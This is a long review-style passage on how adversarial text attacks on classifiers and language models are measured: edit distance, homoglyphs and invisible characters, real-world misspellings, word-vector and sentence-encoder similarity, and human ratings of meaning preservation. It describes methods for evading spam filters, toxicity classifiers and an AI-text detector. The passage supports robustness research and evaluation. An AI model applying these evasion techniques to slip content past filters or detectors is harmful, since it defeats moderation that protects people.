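Edit distance counts every replacement as 1, although a zero resembles an "o" far more than a "k" does. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, measured resemblance in three ways:

- They drew each character on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels and compared the resulting lists of 576 numbers.
- They looked up each character's official description and grouped those that name the same letter, such as "Latin small letter a" and "Latin small letter a with grave".
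- They picked one accented version of each letter by hand.

The first two methods each give a letter 20 neighbours, but on average only four or five appear on both lists. Comparing pixels places "h" near "b", which is a different letter, while comparing descriptions places the Latin "i" near its Cyrillic equivalent, which looks like a mirrored "N". *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) also criticises comparing pixels directly, because many of the neighbours this finds for "Q" do not look like a "Q".

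Eger and colleagues then used a program to replace each character, with a fixed probability, by one of its neighbours, and asked six university employees and students with native or near-native English to write down the original sentences. Even when the program replaced characters with a probability of 80%, the readers recovered at least 93% of them on average, whichever method had supplied the neighbours. They copied 75% of sentences perfectly when the changes were hand-picked accents, compared with 72.5% of unchanged sentences. The errors in unchanged sentences were mostly slips such as the wrong kind of quotation mark.

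By edit distance, a text with 80% of its characters replaced is almost entirely new, so the metric greatly overstates what the reader loses from this kind of change. However, the six readers in the test were trying to decipher the text, and the recipient of a spam message has no reason to make that effort. Numbers were also harder to recover than words. In one of the paper's examples, "3,000 workers" became "3,080 workers", a change that looks small but that readers can't undo unless they know the original figure.

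Readers in the study found text with hand-picked accents much easier to read than text with similar characters chosen by their descriptions, but the language-processing systems lost about as much accuracy with either. A visual distance can therefore estimate how hard the changed text is to read, but it does not predict how well the attack will work.

### Characters that look identical

A homoglyph is a character that looks the same, or almost the same, as another but has a different code. Unicode, the standard that assigns a numeric code to every character, has separate codes for the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic letter of the same shape. Replacing one with the other has an edit distance of 1 and a visual distance of almost 0.

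Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied homoglyphs together with three other changes that leave the displayed text as it was:

- An invisible character takes up no space on the screen.
- A deletion adds a character followed by a backspace that removes it from view.
- A reordering stores characters in a different order and adds control codes that display them in the original one.

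*Bad Characters* measures the attacker's budget in injections. One injection is one invisible character, one homoglyph, one character with its backspace, or one reordering, which adds ten characters to the stored text. The same budget can therefore produce very different edit distances. The paper's title contains 1,000 invisible characters, so its edit distance from the same visible title without them is 1,000.

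A limit on edit distance normally keeps an attacker from making the text unreadable. It does not serve this purpose when the changes are invisible. Boucher and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could make any number of these injections without any visual effect. They suggested instead comparing images of the original and altered texts as displayed, for example by the largest difference between corresponding pixels.

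Edit distance can rank such changes badly. *Pixel-KWS* (2026) describes a system that finds typed keywords in recorded speech and tests it on two altered versions of the phrase "the bridge is closed". One replaces 13 letters with homoglyphs that are almost impossible to tell from the originals, and the other replaces 9 letters with digits, which anyone can see. The first version has the larger edit distance, even though it looks unchanged. At every rate of replacement, a model that processed the keywords as images made fewer errors than one that processed character codes.

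Injecting more homoglyphs does not always help the attacker. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measures homoglyph attacks on a detector of AI-generated text by the share of characters replaced. The detector is built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

| Share replaced | Average replacements | Texts that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% |
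| 20% | 60.2 | 41% |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% |

The edit distance rises by half between the last two rows, but the attacker gains nothing and the reader sees no change. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) uses altered characters as controlled probes of how language models process text, and doesn't treat the amount of change as a cost. One of its methods inserts a large number of characters that carry no information.

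Measuring visual distance requires deciding which characters look alike, and Unicode's equivalence rules cover only part of the problem. According to *Data interference* (2025), two characters or sequences are canonically equivalent if they should always look and behave the same. For example, "é" can be one character, or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Compatibility equivalence covers characters that share an abstract meaning but may look different. Software can convert equivalent forms to a standard one before measuring, which reduces the distance between them to 0. Neither kind of equivalence covers the Latin and Cyrillic "a", because they are different letters with the same shape.

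For such cases, the Unicode Consortium publishes two further lists. As *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains, the first contains characters that fonts are meant to draw identically, and the second contains characters that people commonly confuse. A cost function could assign zero cost to swaps from the first list and a small cost to swaps from the second. The result would still depend on the font. Boucher and colleagues used a single font, Unifont, to decide which characters were visible.

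*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that the listed homoglyphs of a single character vary in how closely they resemble it. One homoglyph of the digit 7 looks quite different from it, while another is easy for people to read. Popular language models recognised many homoglyphs and restored the original character, so the researchers chose replacements that people could read easily but the models failed to identify.

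A homoglyph must also reach the reader's screen intact. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested this by sending altered text messages over SMS and its successor, RCS. Both homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones, so the visual distance of 0 holds in actual use for spam. Look-alike characters also did well with readers in a 2024 shared task, a competition in which several teams attacked the same classifiers.

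### Misspellings that people really write

The methods above generate variant spellings by rule. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead extracted more than 600,000 variants, such as "demokRATs" for "democrats", from 18 million sentences of real online text, much of it abusive.

Le and colleagues used both edit distance and sound to decide which spellings belong to the same word. To compare sounds, they modified Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Their version also treats look-alike symbols as the letters they resemble, so "0" counts as "o", and keeps the first $k+1$ characters instead of only the first. For example, "money" and "many" share the code M500 when $k=0$, but become MO500 and MA500 when $k=1$.

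Two spellings count as variants if they have the same code at level $k$ and an edit distance of at most $d$. Le and colleagues set both $k$ and $d$ to 1 for their attack. The table applies the rule to a few changes.

| Change | Edit distance | Same sound code ($k=1$) | Accepted as a variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| money → m0ney | 1 | yes | yes |
| now → not | 1 | no | no |
| dirty → dirrrty | 2 | yes | no |
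| win → wine | 1 | yes | yes |

The sound code fixes the worst error of edit distance by separating "not" from "now", since only "not" contains a "t". But the rule rejects "dirrrty", which readers would understand, and accepts "wine" for "win". Raising $d$ to 2 would admit "dirrrty", along with more pairs of unrelated words. Le and colleagues called the combined rule a heuristic approximation of preserved meaning. The rule is designed for English and may not work in other languages.

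To find out whether people use these spellings, they generated variants of more than 3,000 offensive words and searched for them in 34 million comments on news sites. The comments contained 55.7% of the variants from their own collection, compared with 7.1% of those from TextBugger, an earlier program that imitates typing errors by rule.

They also showed readers toxic comments that both programs had disguised successfully, giving the original and one version from each program. Readers chose which version better preserved the meaning and, in a separate task, which was more likely to have been written by a person. In both tasks, they could answer that they couldn't decide.

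| Readers | Real misspellings better preserve the meaning | Real misspellings seem more human |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Professional annotators | 0.75 | 0.70 |

A value of 0.5 would mean no preference, and all four differences are statistically significant. Based on the reported statistics, each cell appears to contain only about 45 to 51 judgements, so the exact values are uncertain. The comparison is also relative, so readers could prefer one version without thinking it fully preserved the meaning.

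The readers liked "dummb" as a spelling of "dumb" because it still sounds like the intended word, and disliked "dub" because it is a different word, though each is one edit from the original. Some readers judged a spelling by whether they had seen it on Reddit or YouTube. An edit distance computed from two strings can't account for this familiarity, but a collection of real misspellings does to some extent.

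Preprocessing can remove unusual characters, a weakness that a visual distance does not reflect. When Le and colleagues ran the program that Eger and colleagues had written, its accented letters got at least 99% of the texts past each of three RoBERTa classifiers. Against BERT, an older model that strips accents from its input, the success rate was between 1% and 13%. Pierazzi and colleagues had pointed out the same weakness in unused app permissions.

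Invisible characters can be removed in a similar way. Boucher and colleagues converted altered sentences to images and had a program read the text back before passing it to a translation model. This stopped all attacks that used invisible characters, deletions or reorderings, and most that used homoglyphs, but the program's reading errors made translations of unaltered text about 6% worse.

### Edit distance since 2024

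Despite these alternatives, the plain count of edits remains in use. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) defined the attacker's limit entirely by edit distance in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. A classifier is $k$-robust on a text if no change of at most $k$ edits alters its decision. They chose this distance because replacing whole words often changes the meaning, while changing a few characters usually doesn't. They also allowed only characters already found in the data set, which rules out most exotic homoglyphs.

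The number of possible texts grows quickly with the edit limit. Using the 26 letters and the space, 717 strings lie within one edit of "win money now", including the message itself. Their formula gives an upper bound of about 660,000 for two edits, and a certificate for two edits would have to cover every string in that range. The attack, called Charmer, avoids checking them all. It finds the 20 most promising positions in the text, makes the best single edit there, and repeats until the classifier fails or the limit is reached.

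Charmer always fooled a BERT classifier of film reviews, using 1.47 character edits on average. TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones, succeeded 95% of the time and used 17.17 edits on average. The difference in edits is partly due to counting by character, since replacing even one word takes several edits.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also examined five rules that earlier work had added to keep altered words readable. An attacker who followed them could not:

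- change the same word twice,
- change the first letter of a word,
- change the last letter,
- change words of fewer than four letters,
- use anything but lowercase English letters.

Charmer's success rate against one defence was 0.96% when it followed all five rules and 98.09% when it dropped only the last. Abad Rocamora and colleagues concluded that such defences give a false sense of security, because real attackers insert spaces and symbols freely. They argued that in sentence classification, an attack can lose the meaning of one word as long as the sentence as a whole keeps its meaning.

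That argument depends on the word. The rule about short words forbids changes such as "now" to "new", and dropping it made little difference to the attack. The success rate stayed at 0.96% against the same defence and rose from 70.34% to 74.61% against another. Evaluators can therefore exclude such changes without making the attacker much weaker, at least when the other rules apply.

Edit distance also depends on the writing system. *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish language models, includes altered texts with an average edit distance of 54.2, or about 8% of their length. The figure is high mainly because one alteration replaces every accented Polish letter with its plain equivalent. An automatic similarity score for the same texts averaged 97.6%. A fixed limit of 10 or 20 edits would rule out this replacement in most Polish texts, even though it follows a single rule and takes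 no skill.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also reported a similarity score. It compares sentence vectors, which are lists of numbers meant to be close together when sentences have similar meanings. The table shows averages for four attacks on a BERT classifier of news articles. DeepWordBug is Gao and colleagues' program, and BAE-R, like TextFooler, changes whole words.

| Attack | Edit distance | Similarity score |
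|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 3.68 | 0.95 |
| DeepWordBug | 11.75 | 0.78 |
| BAE-R | 15.07 | 0.97 |
| TextFooler | 53.18 | 0.84 |

The two measures rank the attacks differently. DeepWordBug makes far fewer edits than TextFooler but has a lower similarity score. The score may be right, since a dozen typos can obscure the meaning of a short text. But Le and colleagues had warned that sentence vectors are unsuitable for misspellings, because the models that produce them are trained on mostly correctly spelled text. A low score could therefore mean that the sentence has lost its meaning, or only that the scoring model doesn't recognize misspellings such as "m0ney".

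## Synonyms measured by word vectors and sentence encoders, 2018 to 2021

Sentence vectors grew out of word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, typically 300. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text and gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. Researchers can use the distance between two lists to measure how much the words differ. This measure allows for partial similarity between words such as "link" and "website", which could only be interchangeable or unrelated under Li and Vorobeychik's equivalence classes.

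The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and $-1$ for opposite vectors. Suppose each word's vector had only two numbers, with $(3, 4)$ for "money", $(4, 3)$ for "cash" and $(4, -3)$ for "now". All three vectors have length 5. The similarity of "money" and "cash" is $(12+12)/25 = 0.96$, and that of "money" and "now" is $(12-12)/25 = 0$.

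Some studies instead use Euclidean distance, the $L_2$ norm of the difference between the vectors. If all vectors have length 1, the squared distance equals $2(1-\cos(u,v))$, so the two measures rank pairs of words identically.

### Pushing antonyms apart

Word vectors learned from context alone are similar for "expensive" and "inexpensive", even though replacing one word with the other can reverse a sentence's meaning. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, explained that such opposites occur in nearly identical contexts. In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

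Their method, counter-fitting, adjusts existing vectors with the help of 31,828 pairs of synonyms and 12,802 pairs of antonyms. It measures distance as $d = 1 - \cos(u,v)$ and looks for new vectors that minimise the sum of three penalties:

- Each antonym pair adds $\max(0, 1-d)$, which pushes the two vectors apart until they are at right angles.
- Each synonym pair adds $d$, which pulls the two vectors together.
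- Each pair of words that were close neighbours at the start adds any increase in their distance, which keeps most of the original arrangement intact.

Counter-fitting gives an antonym pair with a cosine of 0.8 an initial penalty of 0.8. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The list no longer contained antonyms, though it included "afford", which is not a synonym.

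Mrkšić and colleagues tested the vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity. Counter-fitting raised the correlation between GloVe's ranking and the human one from 0.41 to 0.58. Individual annotators averaged 0.78. WordNet's antonyms alone raised GloVe's correlation to 0.52, and the synonym list alone raised it to 0.46. In another set of vectors, "dinner" and "breakfast" were still too close after counter-fitting.

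*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduced a successor to counter-fitting that also accounts for how moving a pair of word vectors affects their relation to other words. The main attack studies of the next few years still used counter-fitted vectors.

### Word vectors as limits on an attack

Three attacks from 2018 and 2019 used these distances as limits. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic search, which combines and varies the most promising altered texts over several rounds. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) used a greedy search, which makes the most effective single swap at each step. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler,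 which starts with the words that most affect the classifier's output.

| | Genetic attack | Greedy attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates for each word | 8 nearest | 15 nearest | 50 nearest |
| Limit on each swap | Euclidean distance of 0.5 | none | cosine above 0.7, same part of speech |
| Check on the context or whole text | keeps the 4 candidates that fit the context best | average word vector moves by less than 0.2, text stays about as probable | sentence similarity above a threshold |
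| Cap on words changed | 20% or 25% | 50% | none |

The numbers in the second row are on different scales. If the genetic attack's limit of 0.5 is a Euclidean distance, it corresponds to a cosine of 0.875 for vectors of length 1, which would make it stricter than TextFooler's limit. However, *TextAttack* (2020), a software collection of attacks, lists the limit under the name "max_mse_dist", which suggests a squared distance. In that case, the corresponding cosine is only 0.75.

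In 2018, the genetic attack fooled a neural classifier of film reviews 97% of the time, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A simpler search with the same rules for choosing replacements succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words. The number of changed words therefore depends on the quality of the search as well as the classifier. Researchers still combine genetic search with word vectors. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), for example, uses GloVe to keep the replacements similar in meaning.

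A limit on each swap does not necessarily limit the total change. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the genetic attack that can replace the word in the same position more than once. Two swaps of 0.5 each can end at a word 1.0 away from the original. The paper's own attack prevents this by fixing each original word's synonyms in advance.

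The greedy attack limits the total change to the text, which allows more swaps in longer texts. In a text of $n$ words, replacing a word with one at distance $D$ moves the average vector by $D/n$. If $D$ is 1, a single swap reaches the limit of 0.2 in a five-word text, while a 100-word text allows at least 19 such swaps. Reordering the words doesn't move the average, so the researchers also required that a language model's probability for the text change by a factor of no more than about 7.4. They dropped this second limit for spam, because much of it was already malformed.

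In their 2018 tests, the greedy attack cut the accuracy of a naive Bayes spam filter from 97.1% to 15.1%, and that of a neural filter from 99.1% to 39.8%. Choosing swaps at random left the accuracy almost unchanged. In one successful email, "dear homeowner" became "pricey landowner". "Pricey" is a synonym of "dear" in the wrong sense, the kind of mistake that Karlberger and colleagues' program had made in 2007. The greedy attack can make this mistake because each word has only one vector, whatever the context. Other swaps changed facts, turning "Monday" into "Thursday" and a politician's "fourth" term into "iii".

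TextFooler adds a check on the sentence, in five steps:

1. Delete each word in turn, and rank the words by how much the deletion changes the classifier's scores. Skip common words such as "the" and "none".
2. For the highest-ranked word, collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Insert each remaining candidate into the text, and keep it only if the similarity of the two sentence vectors is above a threshold $\epsilon$.
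5. If any candidates change the classifier's decision, choose the one with the highest sentence similarity and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and go on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues don't give the value of $\epsilon$. They describe step 4 as comparing the altered text with the original, but their printed algorithm compares it with the previous draft. With the printed version, small losses in similarity could add up. In the worst case, three changes that each keep a cosine of 0.9 with the previous draft would reduce the cosine with the original to 0.22.

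The table shows their 2019 results against BERT.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 |
| Real and fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 |
| Single sentences about films | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 |
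| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 |

The sentences were generally less similar when the attack changed more words. Across all of Jin and colleagues' text classifiers, a linear fit on the share of changed words explained 94% of the variation in average similarity. They concluded that both numbers are useful measures of alteration. But such a close fit means that, for these averages, the similarity score added little information beyond the share of changed words.

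How much meaning an attack must preserve depends on the task. Changing "kid" to "girl" rarely affects whether a review is positive. But Jin and colleagues also attacked classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, and there the same change can alter the correct answer. "A kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is.

### Modification rate

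The share of words changed is called the modification rate. For an original text with words $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ and an altered text with words $w'_1, \ldots, w'_n$, it is

$$R(x^A, x') = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } w'_i \neq w_i}{n}.$$

The word substitution rate is the Hamming distance over word positions, divided by the length of the text. Replacing a word counts as one change, rather than two as in a binary bag of words. Changing "win money now" to "win cash now", "win m0ney now" or "win cabbage now" gives the same rate of 1/3, so the rate doesn't distinguish a synonym from a misspelling or an unrelated word. The formula requires texts of equal length, so it doesn't cover adding "not" at the front.

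Wang and colleagues capped this rate at 25% and allowed only replacements within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted vectors. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) used the same distance but allowed at most eight replacements per word. The threshold turns the graded distance back into a yes-or-no list of synonyms, where every listed swap counts the same and the attacker can't use any other.

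A lower modification rate can accompany worse swaps. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's check on sentence similarity, the attack changed 14.8% of the words in the single sentences about films instead of 16.7%, and BERT's accuracy fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%. The attack had improved on both modification rate and success rate, but the average sentence similarity dropped from 0.65 to 0.58, and the new swaps included "mise" for "place" and "diction" for "expressive".

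### Word Mover's Distance

Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*, had already combined word vectors into a distance between whole texts, which need not have the same length. Their Word Mover's Distance first removes very common words. It then gives each text a total weight of 1, divided among its words by frequency, and finds the cheapest way to move the weight from one text's words to the other's:

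$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c(i,j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j T_{ij} = d_i, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = d'_j.$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the weight moved from word $i$ to word $j$, and $c(i,j)$ is the Euclidean distance between their vectors. The constraints require the weight moved from each original word $i$ to total $d_i$, and the weight moved to each new word $j$ to total $d'_j$.

Suppose a spammer changes "win money" to "gain cash", and the word vectors have these distances:

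| | gain | cash |
|---|---|---|
| win | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| money | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Each word has a weight of 1/2. Moving "win" to "gain" and "money" to "cash" has a cost of $0.5 \cdot 0.4 + 0.5 \cdot 0.6 = 0.5$. The opposite pairing has a cost of 1.3, so the distance is the smaller value, 0.5. The $L_1$ cost would be 4 for any two replacements, even unsuitable ones.

This relates to equivalence classes if we set $c$ to 0 for words in the same class and 1 for all others. The constraints limit how many old words one new word can replace. For example, if "money", "cash" and "funds" form a class, changing "win money cash" to "win funds" has an equivalence-based cost of 0. The Word Mover's Distance is 1/6, because "money" and "cash" have 2/3 of the weight and "funds" can receive only 1/2. If both texts have the same number of words and no repetitions, some optimal solution pairs the words one to one.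 If $c$ uses distances between word vectors instead of 0 and 1, equivalence becomes a matter of degree, and the small costs of many imperfect synonyms add up.

The measure works poorly for other kinds of change. Suppose the original message is "win 900 dollars", and "win" is 0.6 from "earn", 1.3 from "900" and 1.2 from "dollars". Suppose also that "900" and "100" are only 0.3 apart, since numbers occur in similar contexts.

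| Modified message | Kind of change | Word Mover's Distance |
|---|---|---|
| earn 900 dollars | synonym | 0.20 |
| w1n 900 dollars | misspelling | 0.42 |
| win 100 dollars | changed number | 0.10 |
| not win 900 dollars | negation | 0 |

Two of the problems don't depend on the distances between words, which are invented. Kusner and colleagues removed words on a standard list that includes "not", so adding "not" to a sentence does not change the measured distance. They also dropped words that had no vector, so a misspelling counts as a deletion, as "m0ney" does for a filter whose vocabulary lacks it.

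Kusner and colleagues proved that the distance between two texts' average word vectors is never more than their Word Mover's Distance. If both use the same words and vectors, the greedy attack's limit on the average is therefore weaker than the same limit on Word Mover's Distance would be. This is because two swaps that move the average in opposite directions can cancel out, while Word Mover's Distance adds up how far each word has to move. Wang and colleagues mention an attack from 2018 that used Word Mover's Distance to try to preserve meaning.

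### BERTScore

To speed up their calculation, Kusner and colleagues also tried dropping one of the two constraints, which lets each word move all its weight to the nearest word in the other text. *BERTScore* (2019) describes a score that matches words in a similar way but takes their vectors from BERT, which gives the same word different vectors in different sentences. "Dear" at the start of a letter and "dear" meaning expensive can therefore be closest to different words.

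Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between word $i$ of the modified text, which has $m$ words, and word $j$ of the original, which has $n$. The formulas, which appear in full in *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), are

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j s_{ij}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision, $P$, is low if the modified text contains words with no close match in the original. Recall, $R$, is low if the original contains words with no close match in the modified text.

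A suitable synonym has a close match, so it hardly lowers the score. Changing a number probably has little effect too, since the new number has a similar context. BERT splits unfamiliar strings into shorter pieces, so a misspelled word still gets vectors, but they may be far from those of the correct word.

For a negation, suppose each unchanged word has a similarity of 0.95 with its counterpart, and the highest similarity between "not" and any word in the original is 0.5. Changing "win 900 dollars" to "not win 900 dollars" gives $R = 0.95$, $P = (3 \cdot 0.95 + 0.5)/4 \approx 0.84$ and $F \approx 0.89$. Adding "not" to a 30-word original gives $F \approx 0.94$, close to the 0.95 that the unchanged words alone would give.

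Recall alone is even less sensitive to additions, because an added "not" can lower it only by changing the vectors of the words around it. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) used a version of recall, with more weight on rare words, to penalise changes of meaning in an attack that rewrites whole sentences. The attack succeeded against a BERT news classifier 81.2% of the time, with an average sentence-encoder similarity of 0.72.

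A BERTScore also depends on the model that supplies the vectors. The original paper recommends $F$ for evaluating translations and a large version of RoBERTa for English text, but finds no configuration that is clearly best. BLEURT, a related score, comes from a model trained on human ratings rather than from a fixed formula.

### Sentence encoders

A sentence encoder turns a text into a single vector, so comparing two texts requires only one cosine. TextFooler uses the *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), which has two versions. The simpler one averages the vectors of all words and all pairs of neighbouring words, and a neural network turns the average into 512 numbers. The other gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. According to *Are Classes Clusters?* (2021), this version is more accurate, but its computing time grows with the square of the sentence length.

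In the simpler version, replacing one word changes one word vector and at most two pair vectors, whether the new word is a synonym, a misspelling or a different number. The effect on the score depends on how much these vectors change and how the network processes the average. Adding "not" to the front of a message adds one word vector and one pair vector. The pair lets the encoder treat "not win" differently from "win", but the calculation doesn't guarantee that reversing the meaning will lower the score more than a synonym would.

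On sentences averaging eight words, removing TextFooler's similarity check lowered the average similarity score only from 0.45 to 0.44. Jin and colleagues attributed the small drop to the encoder, which they considered less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts shorter than about 20 words.

The encoder's developers compared sentences by the angle between their vectors instead of its cosine, and found that angles worked better in tests of sentence similarity. Angles also obey the triangle inequality, which $1-\cos$ violates. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, $1-\cos$ is 0.29 for each 45-degree step but 1 for the full 90 degrees, which is more than the two steps combined.

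### Distances supplied by the user

Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, left the choice of distance to the user. In their formulation, an attack succeeds if

$$f(x') = y' \quad \text{and} \quad d(x^A, x') \le \gamma,$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $y'$ the label the attacker wants. The distance $d$ is a list of one or more numbers, and each must stay within its own bound in the list $\gamma$. For text, Kuleshov and colleagues used the greedy attack's two limits, on the average word vector and on the probability of the text. A user could add a third distance that is 0 if all numbers and negations are unchanged and infinite otherwise.

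Kuleshov and colleagues' main new example was DNA. Genes encode proteins in codons, three-letter groups of A, C, G and T, and different codons can stand for the same amino acid, as GAA and GAG do for glutamic acid. They set the distance between two sequences to 0 if swapping such codons turns one into the other, and to infinity otherwise, and allowed only changes with distance 0. Codons for the same amino acid form separate groups, unlike words that differ by a few letters or have nearby vectors, so a chain of permitted swaps never changes the protein.

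The classifiers had to distinguish the coding sequences of mouse genes from copies in which half the letters had been changed at random. The table shows their accuracy in 2021.

| Classifier | Original sequences | After codon swaps |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM neural network | 94.6% | 8.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 90.8% | 8.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 88.5% | 8.7% |

The attack changed 9–10% of the letters for the two neural networks and about 5% for naive Bayes. Naive Bayes was easier to fool by modification rate, but the chosen distance is 0 for all of these attacks. Training the LSTM to withstand small changes in its internal vectors raised its accuracy under attack to 33.9%.

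Even an exact distance can leave out something relevant to the task. Species differ in which of several equivalent codons they use most, so a classifier of mouse genes may reasonably respond to a codon swap that leaves the protein unchanged. Kuleshov and colleagues classified proteins represented as networks of connected points, and set the distance to 0 if two networks differed only in the numbering of their points. This distance avoids the problem because the numbering carries no information about the protein, yet renumbering lowered the accuracy on one data set from 65.4% to 30.1%.

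Kuleshov and colleagues also explained why a classifier would give equivalent words different weights. In a limited amount of training data, some words occur more often in one class by pure chance. If $V$ words are unrelated to the class and each makes up a share $p$ of a training text of $D$ words, the expected number of misleading words is at least

$$V\left(1 - \Phi\left(\frac{t}{\sigma}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right).$$

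Here $t$ is the logarithm of how many times more frequent a word must be in the class the attacker wants, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a million words of training text and 50,000 unrelated words that each make up one word in 100,000, the formula gives a lower bound of about 700 words that appear at least twice as often in that class. The bound is loose, and the expected number is several thousand. An attacker can exploit any of them that is a synonym of a word in the message.

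Kuleshov and colleagues could verify that a modified DNA or network input was equivalent to the original. For text, they thought similarity could be measured only qualitatively, so they relied on human judgement to compare their examples with those of earlier attacks.

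## What human readers say about the similarity scores, 2019 to 2026

Jin and colleagues also asked people to rate some of TextFooler's output, and their similarity scores were higher than the sentence encoder's. The sample was 100 altered sentences about films and 100 from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another. Two native English speakers compared each altered sentence with its original and called it similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). Their average scores were 0.91 for the film sentences and 0.86 for SNLI. The encoder's averages in the full tests of the same two attacks were 0.67 and 0.45.

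In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the original and altered texts side by side, with the differing characters highlighted, and asked whether "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". Workers answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each attack and data set, ten workers rated each of 100 altered texts. Morris and colleagues considered the meaning preserved if the average rating was at least 4 ("agree"). Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those altered by Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack averaged 2.70.

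On the film sentences alone, TextFooler averaged 3.37, or 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues' judges gave 0.91. The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap. As Morris and colleagues point out, people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. But the two studies also attacked different classifiers. The later study may also have tested looser swaps, since Morris and colleagues list TextFooler's minimum cosine similarity for a swapped word as 0.5, while Jin and colleagues report 0.7.

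The workers also disagreed with one another. On average, the most popular of the five answers got only about five of the ten votes.

### Higher thresholds, far fewer attacks

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that would match human judgement. Workers first rated pairs of words, and the researchers used these ratings to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 for each swap. With that limit, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99 and had workers rate 100 texts from each. At 0.98, the average answer was "agree". These sentence similarities come from a BERT-based encoder, so we can't compare 0.98 directly with thresholds for the Universal Sentence Encoder. The stricter attack also rejected any change in which a grammar checker found a new error.

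| Texts | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success, before and after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% | 71.1 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% | 87.9 |
| Single sentences about films | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% | 76.0 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% | 87.3 |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% | 80.3 |

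The word threshold caused most of the fall in the success rate. On the single sentences about films, removing only that threshold raised the rate from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

Morris and colleagues concluded that BERT is fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. However, Hauser and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a threshold set at the score where people agree on average also rejects some good swaps that score lower. Success rates measured with such a threshold may therefore be too low.

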